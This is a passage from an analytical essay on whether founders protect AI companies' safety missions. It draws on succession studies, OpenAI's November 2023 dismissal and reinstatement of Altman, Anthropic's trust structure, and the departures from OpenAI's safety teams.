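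Critics replied that Graham drew his examples from successes such as Airbnb and Apple and left out founders who had run failing companies the same way. Others pointed to hired chief executives who had transformed large companies, such as Satya Nadella at Microsoft. Both are fair objections to the essay as management advice. But even if Graham is right, his essay is about how closely leaders manage, not what they want. If founders can push through decisions that a hired manager couldn't, they can also push through a decision to drop a safety or mission commitment.

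Some evidence suggests that founders make companies easier to change. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) compared American start-ups whose founders had died prematurely with similar start-ups that had not lost a founder. A founder's death is rarely related to how the business was doing, so it gives a cleaner comparison than a dismissal or resignation. The start-ups that lost a founder became less likely to change. According to *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, a Rice Business article from one author's university, the study covered 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015 and counted a company as changing if it moved to a different location or industry.

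The size of the effect is uncertain, because the universities of the study's two authors report different figures. Rice Business reports that the likelihood of a major change fell by about 24%, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* gives about 50%. In both accounts, the effect was stronger in recessions. It was weaker when the founder had long experience in the start-up's industry, apparently because such founders were themselves more reluctant to leave that industry.

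These results are evidence against the idea that a company drifts from its original course as soon as its founder is gone. They are weaker evidence against the broader argument that founders protect a mission, because a premature death is unplanned, whereas investors who replace a founder often want a new direction and choose a successor to provide it. A company can also drop a safety promise without relocating or changing industry.

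Chief executives depend on colleagues to carry out their plans, and some of the mission may rest with those colleagues. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues also studied premature deaths, comparing roughly 25,000 start-ups that had lost a member of the initial team with closely matched start-ups that had not. Losing an "early joiner", a non-founder employed in the first year, reduced employment and revenue by roughly 6%, and the effect had not faded ten years later. Losing someone hired in the second year caused a dip that lasted only two or three years. Losing a founder did more harm than losing an early joiner, mostly because the company became more likely to close.

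Choi and colleagues' explanation is that the first team creates the company's norms, routines and unwritten knowledge, which leave with its members. They studied jobs and sales, but a company's attitude to safety could plausibly depend on the first team in the same way. If so, a founder-CEO who stays while the early researchers leave might preserve less of the mission than supporters of the argument assume. The study counts the three best-paid people on a new corporation's payroll as founders, so some of them may have been senior employees instead. J. Daniel Kim worked on both this study and the one on organisational change, and both use US Census Bureau data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

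Founders also affect whether employees stay. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper in a Census Bureau series, studied founders' premature deaths and found that losing a founder significantly increased employee turnover, particularly at older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. A hired successor may therefore take over without many of the people who believed in the mission, which could weaken it even if the successor is sincere.

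Employees may also leave because of what the leaders do. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied young high-technology companies whose leaders changed the "employment model", their basic idea of how to organise and treat staff. These changes raised turnover, especially among the most senior employees, which then hurt performance. They suggested that long-serving employees had become disenchanted. A founder who stays can cause this as easily as a new chief executive, so departures of long-serving researchers may be a consequence of a weakened commitment as well as a cause.

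All this assumes that leaders make a substantial difference, which scholars have disputed. Haveman and Khaire's review of earlier work lists studies in which a new leader improved performance, studies in which a new leader harmed it, and several that found no difference, including three that compared companies run by founders with companies run by others. Some theorists concluded that managers' actions are largely symbolic because markets and the organisation's structure leave them little choice. This seems too strong for a company where the chief executive can approve a release or withdraw a safety rule alone, but it is closer to the truth when all its competitors press it toward the same choice.

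### How owners choose successors

Investors often replace founders who have done well. Wasserman (2003), in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, followed 202 internet companies and found what he called "paradoxes of success": a founder-CEO's chance of being replaced rose sharply after the company finished developing its product, and again after each round of outside funding. A founder with the technical skill to build the first product may not be able to run the several departments needed to sell it, and each funding round gives investors more power to insist on a new chief executive.

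Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018), in *Technical Specialized Knowledge and Founder Leadership at Initial Public Offering*, looked for the same pattern in 2,217 American companies that listed their shares between 1992 and 2002. Founders were still chief executives at about 47% of them. Each additional round of venture capital lowered the likelihood of having a founder-CEO by 2.8%, which supports Wasserman. Sales growth made no difference, which does not support him, but his original study never tested sales growth, so this is not strictly a failed replication. The 2018 study also measured growth crudely, as total sales divided by the company's age, which captures size better than growth.

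Eckhardt and colleagues suggest another reading of the funding result, that companies may need more rounds because they aren't earning enough. In that case, raising money isn't much of a success and the paradox largely disappears. They also found that founders were somewhat more likely to remain chief executive where more of the top executives held PhDs, by 2.3% for each one, and slightly less likely to where research and development spending was high. Frontier AI developers have many PhDs and enormous research budgets, so the first finding would suggest that their founders are more likely to stay and the second that they are less likely to.

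Who the investors are also seems to matter. Annamaria Conti and Stuart Graham reported in a 2020 study, *Valuable Choices*, that start-ups backed by prominent venture capitalists were more likely to replace a founding chief executive. Such investors have wide networks for recruiting a successor, and a founder would find it hard to defy them.

Executives who replaced founders often came from large, established companies. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) covers venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. According to its Internet Appendix, the successors' most common previous employers were IBM (59), Oracle (57) and Hewlett-Packard (43). People with that background may care about a start-up's mission, but that is unlikely to be why investors approached them.

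The evidence for this premise is therefore fairly good for ordinary start-ups, but AI companies differ in some relevant ways. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and Anthropic's trustees could put the mission first when choosing a chief executive, and have at least formal reasons to do so. Several founders, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, control enough votes that investors can't replace them. A hired successor may have spent years at the lab, as Kavukcuoglu had at DeepMind. Investors can also put pressure on a founder who stays, since the company still needs their money.

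### Selection effects and the non-compete study

Even if companies weaken their promises more often after a founder leaves, the departure may not be the cause. Boards mostly replace leaders at companies that are already in trouble or changing, which makes the comparison with other companies misleading. This is a selection effect. Stability AI, for example, was short of money when its founder resigned in 2024, and a company in that position might have dropped expensive commitments under any leader.

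Ewens and Marx found a striking example. In their summary of the research, at least one founder lost his or her position at 15% of 11,929 start-ups. A plain comparison suggests that this was bad for business. In one version of the analysis, start-ups that replaced a founder were about 6 percentage points less likely to list their shares or achieve an attractive sale. But struggling start-ups may be more likely to replace their founders, and less able to attract good successors. To separate the effect of replacement from the reasons for it, the researchers used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, contracts in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. The method works as follows:

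1. Look for something that affects whether a start-up replaces its founder but does not otherwise affect whether it succeeds. Economists call this an instrument.
2. Strict enforcement of non-compete agreements makes it harder to hire an experienced executive from another company, and therefore harder to replace a founder.
3. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 states changed their rules, some making enforcement stricter and others making it looser. Founders became less likely to be replaced where enforcement tightened and more likely where it loosened.
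4. Estimate how much the legal changes altered the likelihood of replacement, and set aside differences that arose for other reasons, such as poor sales.
5. Check whether start-ups did better when the law had made replacement easier.

In a made-up example, a stricter law reduces the number of replacements from 15 to 10 in every 100 start-ups, and two fewer start-ups succeed. If the law affected success only by preventing replacements, each of the five prevented replacements would have raised a start-up's chance of success by 40 percentage points (two divided by five).

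In the *Internet Appendix* version of the analysis, the 6-point disadvantage from replacing founders became a 42-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 73 points. Replacing founders in the most senior posts mattered more than replacing those in lower ones. Replacement also seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether, although 38% of the replaced founders whose careers the researchers could trace stayed on in another role. Investors may therefore have a commercial reason to want a demoted founder gone, even one who might protect the mission from inside.

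The method assumes that non-compete laws affect a start-up's success only by changing whether its founder is replaced. Strict rules could also make it harder to hire engineers or salespeople, in which case some of the apparent benefit of replacing founders would come from easier hiring. Ewens and Marx found no clear link between the legal changes and the number of listings and sales in a state, which is reassuring, though that test was not very precise either. The estimate also applies only to start-ups where the supply of outside executives determined whether the founder was replaced. It is little guide to what happens when a founder leaves by choice, or to California, where most non-compete agreements are already void. Ewens was also an adviser to and investor in Correlation Ventures, the firm that supplied the data. That is no reason to reject the result, but it is relevant because the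 paper concludes that venture capitalists add value.

The more useful lesson for AI companies is that comparing companies that changed leader with those that didn't can get the direction of the effect wrong. Correcting for selection reversed the conclusion about business performance. It might also reverse conclusions about safety and mission commitments, but no one has run the equivalent test, and there are too few AI companies to run it on.

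### What the studies measured

Nearly all these studies measured value, growth, survival or staff turnover. None tested whether a company kept a stated promise, and several would have counted a broken promise as a success.

| Study | What the researchers measured | How a weakened promise might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Haveman and Khaire | Whether a magazine closed | A magazine that softened its beliefs and survived counts as a success |
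| Wasserman (2017) | Valuation | Dropping a costly promise could raise it |
| Ewens and Marx | Listing or attractive sale | A sale to a buyer who abandons the promise counts as a success |
| Kim and Kim | A move to another industry or location | Not at all, if the company stays where it is |
| Choi and colleagues | Employment, revenue and survival | Not at all, if the company keeps growing |
| Baron, Hannan and Burton | Staff turnover and later performance | Indirectly, if senior staff leave in protest |

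The two studies of which founders keep their jobs, by Wasserman in 2003 and by Eckhardt and colleagues, do not cover what successors did after taking over.

Better business performance under a successor doesn't rule out harm to the mission, and may even result from it. Wasserman (2017) argues that a new chief executive can do things the founder can't, and things the founder won't, such as abandoning an early strategy or parting with early employees. In most start-ups those changes are useful. But in a company that has promised to forgo some profit for safety, the founder's refusal to make such changes may protect that promise, and a successor could make the company more valuable by weakening that commitment. The studies don't establish that this happens, since a successor might equally improve sales and keep the promise.

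### A two-by-two test for AI companies

Case studies of AI companies can at least record the commitments directly. One simple way to sort the cases is by whether the leader changed and whether the commitment weakened. A commitment counts as weakened if the company removed it, narrowed it, or acted against it while it was still in force.

| | Commitment kept | Commitment weakened |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader changed** | Counts against the founder argument | Fits the founder argument, but other explanations too |
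| **Leader stayed** | Fits the founder argument, but may only mean that nothing tested the promise | Needs another explanation |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework belongs in the bottom right cell, since Amodei was in charge before and after. The argument is about tendencies, so one such case doesn't refute it. Testing it means comparing how often commitments weaken after a change of leader with how often they weaken without one. If they weakened at six of eight companies that changed leader and at three of four that didn't, the rate would be 75% in both groups, and the six cases would be no evidence that the change of leader mattered.

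A company may weaken a commitment for reasons other than a change of leader. Competition may make a promise too risky for one company to keep alone, or the promise may become expensive. Fear of lawsuits may lead a company to stop publishing its models or data, though legal pressure can also make it keep a promise that a regulator can enforce. Selection effects, by contrast, explain why a change of leader and a weakened commitment occur together without one causing the other.

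| Explanation | Where most cases should fall | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Founders protect the mission | Leader changed and commitment weakened; leader stayed and commitment kept | The weakening starts after the departure, and the successor makes the decision |
| Competition | Commitment weakened, whoever leads, at companies with close rivals | Rivals loosen similar promises at about the same time |
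| Cost | Expensive commitments weakened and cheap ones kept, whoever leads | The company gives up the costliest promises first |
| Legal exposure | Weakened where the promise invites lawsuits, kept where someone can enforce it | The change follows a lawsuit, a new law or a settlement |
| Selection effects | Leader changed and commitment weakened; leader stayed and commitment kept | Money trouble, a sale or a new strategy comes before both |

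The argument that founders protect a mission predicts the same pattern of cases as selection effects do, so counting cases can't separate the two, but dates can help. If a company had begun to loosen its promise while the founder was still in charge, the founder's departure is unlikely to be the original cause, although it may have sped up the change. If the company was healthy, its rivals were keeping similar promises and the new chief executive dropped the promise within months, the founder argument looks much stronger. Researchers may also resign because the company has already weakened a commitment, and counting that as a harmful change of leader would treat a result as a cause.

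A founder's handover to a hired chief executive directly tests the argument that founders protect a mission. The departure of safety researchers under a chief executive who stays tests a related claim, that colleagues help hold the leader to the mission. Treating the two as one kind of transition could hide a real effect of one if the other has none.

The sample of companies is also uneven. Journalists write about departures and broken promises, and rarely about a chief executive who stays and keeps a promise, so the bottom left cell will probably undercount such cases. That would make commitments seem less secure under continuing leaders than they are, and so understate any protection founders provide. The cases are not fully independent either. Many of the companies had the same rivals and investors and faced the same chip shortages in the same few years, and several founders of the newer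 companies had left the older ones.

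## Who can remove a chief executive

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, but people without a vote can sometimes reverse the decision. Employees can resign, investors can hold back money, and a supplier of computing power can offer its machines to the dismissed leader instead. AI developers are especially vulnerable to this pressure because they depend on outside money and on researchers who can easily leave.

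A nonprofit or trust can hold a leader to a mission commitment only if its threat to replace that leader is believable. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Anthropic's trustees have never had to remove a chief executive. At the chip maker Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry, the founder resigned in November 2026 within days of a scandal.

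### OpenAI's board and its doubts about Altman

In November 2023, six directors controlled OpenAI through its nonprofit. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, who neither worked there nor owned shares in it, were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Microsoft had no seat. Three directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so dismissing Altman took four votes instead of the five that a board of nine would have needed.

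The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most work) benefits humanity. OpenAI's description of its structure named humanity, not investors, as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary. The directors could therefore lawfully make a decision that cost investors a lot of money if they believed it served the mission.

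OpenAI's directors had little independent information for deciding whether to remove Sam Altman. They relied mostly on his reports and their own contacts, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Office hours at which employees could talk to the directors had lapsed during the pandemic. Hao's book draws on more than 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI staff.

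Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. In one case, she and Sutskever had agreed how to divide responsibilities between him and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, and she asked Altman to keep to the plan. Pachocki then went to Altman and heard something different. Toner suggested setting Altman specific targets and reviewing them after twelve months. Sutskever expected Altman to meet the targets without changing how he managed people.

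A paper Toner co-wrote made matters worse. It argued that the release of ChatGPT had added to competitive pressure in the industry, and contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman objected to public criticism from a director. In Hao's account, Altman told Sutskever that another director agreed Toner should go, but that director denied it when Sutskever asked her. The Decoder also reported the alleged campaign to remove Toner, and noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had sources supporting the allegation. If it is true, the directors could no longer trust what Altman, whom they supervised, told them about one another.

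That autumn Sutskever sent fellow directors about seventy pages of staff messages, personnel documents and commentary, in a form that disappeared after reading. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, the first item on his list of Altman's habits was lying. Sutskever did not claim to have one decisive piece of evidence. The accumulated material persuaded the independent directors, but it later proved hard to explain to anyone else.

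### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati of their decision by video and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted and said she was confident she could explain the change to other executives and Microsoft. The directors kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would block it, and they did not ask him to respond to their concerns.

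Sutskever dismissed Altman on a video call on Friday. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, which had hindered its work. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a question about whether a particular event had led to the dismissal. Sutskever said he could not give details and told staff to read the announcement again.

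On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication and was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's financial, safety or security practices. He thereby ruled out most of the reasons that might have persuaded employees to accept the dismissal. By then investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return. Thrive was arranging to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

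Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati supported his return, and the directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear promised an independent investigation and said the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Bloomberg reported that Shear would not stay unless the directors could document their reasons for the dismissal.

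Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced early on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at his company. Staff then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of the company's 770 employees joined the threat. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

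The remaining directors also faced legal pressure. In her first interview after the dismissal, Toner said a lawyer for the company had tried to intimidate the directors by telling them they would breach their duties if OpenAI collapsed (Robison, 2023). Toner answered that the mission came before the company's survival. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duty, but staff quoted a similar remark in their letter as proof that the directors were unfit to govern.

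They reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but without a board seat, and he accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

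Altman was gone too briefly for us to learn much from the case about how a successor treats a mission. OpenAI's formal commitments survived. The nonprofit kept control, and in December the company published a new safety framework that let the board reverse management's decisions about releases. The lasting change was to the board, which lost three of the four members who had been willing to use the nonprofit's most serious power, firing the chief executive.

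### What investigators, witnesses and authors added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale criticised the process because the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

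Both sides could claim support from that summary. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence against Altman. The directors who received the report had taken office as part of the deal that brought him back.

Toner gave her own account in May 2024. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* examined her five examples separately, which is sensible because some are more serious than others. ChatGPT began as a modest research preview, so failing to mention it may have been thoughtless.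 OpenAI described Altman's ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement from which he did not profit. Misinforming directors about safety processes would be more serious. It would make their loss of trust a safety concern as well, because a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe what the chief executive tells it.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman for the independent directors, and that many of its screenshots came from Murati. He also wrote a memo about Brockman, which may explain why the *New Yorker* gave a higher page count. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until Altman's allies no longer held a majority on the board. He attributed the rushed process to the directors' inexperience. He also described discussions that weekend about a merger with Anthropic,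 whose leaders would have taken over. The discussions came to nothing, but they would probably not have reassured staff who saw Anthropic as a rival.

In a November 2026 interview on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast, Toner said she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). She added that people would be in a bad position if their hopes for the future depended on one person being trustworthy, and argued for different structures that involve more people. OpenAI's unusual structure in 2023 was already designed partly to avoid that dependence, and its failure is a reason to examine what a board needs besides the legal power to dismiss.

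### Was the explanation at fault, or the structure?

Critics of how the directors handled the removal argue that the directors lost because they gave employees only one vague sentence to justify removing a popular leader just before a large share sale. Microsoft and Murati might have defended the decision if the directors had given them evidence beforehand. An inquiry that heard Altman's response would have given the board something to publish. WilmerHale's criticisms fit this explanation, as does Shear's demand for documents.

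Murati and Sutskever signed the letter even though they had supplied much of the board's evidence and knew it better than almost anyone. More information would have persuaded some of their colleagues, but it did not keep these two on the board's side once the company seemed likely to fall apart. Toner has also said that staff feared retaliation and believed they had to choose between Altman and the destruction of OpenAI.

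Supporters of the structural explanation think the decision would have failed however it was announced. Most employees had held equity since the company created its for-profit arm in 2019, and the planned sale would have let them turn some of it into cash. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat much easier to carry out, because they could expect to keep their colleagues, their computing resources and perhaps their pay. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

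Saying that the directors' decision to remove Altman "could not work" is still too strong. Signing a letter is much easier than moving to Microsoft, and the directors gave in before anyone found out how many employees would have gone. Money was also only one motive, since many employees sincerely believed that Altman was good for the mission and that the directors had behaved badly. The share sale and Microsoft's offer gave staff and investors strong reasons to oppose the decision, and the directors' poor explanation gave those who might have hesitated no reason to support it.

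The power to walk out may also protect a company from a mistaken board. *Fortune* compared OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought it. After a dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territories, seven US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. Fried, a critic of the arrangement quoted by *Fortune*, said the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much damage it did to Unilever, and could not easily be removed. Directors with no money at stake can put the mission first, but others may be harmed if their judgement is poor.

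### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its trust before the events at OpenAI. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes Class T shares, which let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that the trustees can remove the directors they elect.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to vote for it, or replace those directors with people who would. This extra step could delay an urgent removal, but it also lets the trustees change the board without removing the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors had no comparable option.

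Board vacancies can weaken the trust considerably. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors gained a majority earlier in 2026 with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another trust-appointed director, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, who is the chief executive, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive normally breaks ties, but he would presumably not be allowed to vote on his own dismissal. Even then, if the other two shareholder-chosen directors had opposed the dismissal, all three trust-appointed directors would have had to support it. The trustees could have restored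 their majority at any time by filling the seat.

The trust has also had vacancies. Anthropic originally described a body of five trustees. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. According to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, joining Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat was therefore still empty days before the company filed to list its shares.

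All four trustees have experience in public life, but none is known mainly for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That does not necessarily make it worse at removing a chief executive, because judging a leader's honesty takes no technical training. The trustees might be slower to recognise that a technical safety commitment had weakened, although the company's policy now lets them ask for outside reviews.

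The trustees have no financial stake, but the directors they choose may have one. A charitable fund established by Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and a trust-appointed director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express. Hastings wouldn't personally own those shares, so this is a mild concern, but it would be larger if trust-appointed directors came to hold substantial stakes themselves.

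#### Changes for the share listing

The listing strengthened the founders more than the trust. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), the founders' special share lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not, and any four of the seven founders can direct its use. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She would therefore help choose candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother.

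Outsiders have long found it hard to tell who could override the trustees. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026 *loops* noted that the trust agreement was still unpublished and that the company's charter contained no way to overrule the trust, so any way to do so had to be in the agreement. The filing later that month described new shares that give employees a vote on limited matters.

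If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Anthropic's staff have a formal way to exercise the kind of power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to resign. That could protect the company from rash trustees. It would also make the trust weakest when it most needed to act, since founders and staff are most likely to unite against it in a dispute over a popular founder. The reaction of the other six founders would probably decide the outcome. If they backed the trustees, staff would have leaders to follow and a plausible successor. If they backed Amodei, the trustees would face opponents who had votes and were more united than those OpenAI's directors faced.

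### Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. An Associated Press report carried by WSVN described him as its largest individual shareholder, but he held under 4% of the shares, and each share has one vote. Nvidia had no succession plan. According to CNN, Huang had once told Bloomberg that the company "was built so that I know how to run it". Mowshowitz argued in *AI #194* that Huang had deliberately made himself impossible to dismiss, with more than fifty people reporting directly to him. Huang might have chosen that arrangement for other reasons, but it made him harder to replace.

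On Sunday 8 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an extramarital affair but did not name the other person. His admission followed press reports about his relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. The board announced an investigation but expressed confidence in him, saying it had no reason to believe he had compromised national security or company secrets. On Wednesday the *New York Times* reported a second affair, with an executive who reported to him, and the directors met that night to consider removing him. He resigned on Thursday as president, chief executive and director, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*.

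Nvidia's board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair. The company's shares fell 14% when trading opened but recovered to about 4% down by midday. A few days of share prices cannot show whether Nvidia will do well without a founder long associated with its success.

Nvidia's announcement gave no reason for Huang's departure, so its board formally explained even less than OpenAI's had. The board had little need to explain, because the press had already reported the story and Huang had admitted part of it. He also didn't contest the outcome. Elon Musk said it "would be an honor" to hire him, but no rival could quickly have taken on Nvidia's tens of thousands of employees as well.

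### Conditions that let a board's decision stand

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | Nvidia, November 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal power to dismiss | Four of six directors | A majority of directors | A majority of directors; the trust chooses four of seven |
| Leader's allies with votes | Two directors, including Altman himself | Huang's own small stake | Founders elect three directors; with staff they may be able to overrule the trust |
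| Reason known to the public | One vague sentence | Detailed press reports and a partial admission | No dismissal so far |
| Successor | Two interim leaders in three days | A long-serving finance chief | No dismissal so far |
| Where staff could go | Microsoft offered everyone a job | No single employer could absorb them | Several well-funded rivals |
| Outcome | Altman returned in five days | Huang stayed out | No dismissal so far |

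Nvidia's directors had two advantages over OpenAI's. Outsiders could judge the reason for the departure themselves, and a senior colleague took over and kept the job. OpenAI's board also expected Murati to keep the job, but she had accepted it before she knew how staff would react. A board can rely much less on a successor's agreement if it has not discussed with her what she will do when employees and investors demand the old leader back.

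Consulting widely beforehand might have helped OpenAI's directors avoid this, though it would have given Altman time to organise. Before any dispute begins, a board can reduce the problem by talking regularly to staff without the chief executive present, naming an emergency successor and keeping a record that it could later publish. It can also try to negotiate contracts that stop a major supplier from hiring the company's staff in bulk. OpenAI's board would have struggled to get this term from Microsoft, which had much more money than OpenAI and was hard to replace.

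Directors are more likely to succeed in removing a chief executive for conduct that has little to do with the company's mission than for weakening that mission. A personal scandal is comparatively easy to understand, and few employees will threaten to resign to defend a leader over one. A board that believes its chief executive has misled it about safety will often have to rely on private messages, confidential sources and its own judgement about a pattern of behaviour. The chief executive can offer a plausible innocent explanation for each item, as Altman and OpenAI did.

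## OpenAI's safety leaders leave while the chief executive stays

Sam Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, apart from the five days after the board dismissed him in November 2023. Most of the people who led the company's safety work under him have since left or moved to other jobs. OpenAI is therefore a good case for testing whether senior colleagues help hold a chief executive to a mission commitment.

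OpenAI has usually responded to these departures by saying that the work continues, and that safety staff influence models more when they work alongside the researchers who build them. Checking those claims means following what happened to each team and promise after its leader left.

### The exit that produced Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years and that several colleagues were going with him. They founded Anthropic in 2021. All seven of its co-founders had worked at or with OpenAI.

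Many people assumed the group had left in protest at commercialisation, because OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei rejected that explanation in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, pointing out that he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI responsibly, and that he thought it more productive to start a company than to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

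In its announcement, OpenAI praised Amodei and said the departing group planned a project with less product development and more research. Mira Murati took over research alongside products and partnerships. In January 2021 Jan Leike joined to lead alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. The safety work therefore continued after its first large loss of people, but those who left formed a rival where unhappy safety researchers could do the same work. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI staff had moved there by July 2026.

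### The Superalignment team and its 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over that period. Because the promise did not cover later purchases, it would have taken up a smaller share of the company's computing power every year as OpenAI bought more.

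*Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that management had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to getting the promised 20%. The *New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation put the share at between 1% and 2%, according to people who had worked on or with the team. These figures rest on the memories of people who had reason to be disappointed, so the exact share is uncertain. But OpenAI has mostly disputed what the promise meant, which suggests that the team itself did not get 20%.

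In the summer of 2024, answering questions from US senators, OpenAI said the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI had called the team its main bet and expected others to contribute. But OpenAI had also said the computers were for aligning superintelligent systems. Safety work across the company could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, which OpenAI would have had to pay for anyway. If that work counted, the company could keep its promise without doing much of the research it had announced.

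Sutskever resigned on 14 May 2024, six months after voting to dismiss Altman. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. Leike resigned within hours. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*.

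Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under terms that let it cancel the shares of those who refused. Polite farewells from before then are therefore weak evidence that the people leaving were content. Altman apologised after the news site Vox published the terms, and said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's shares.

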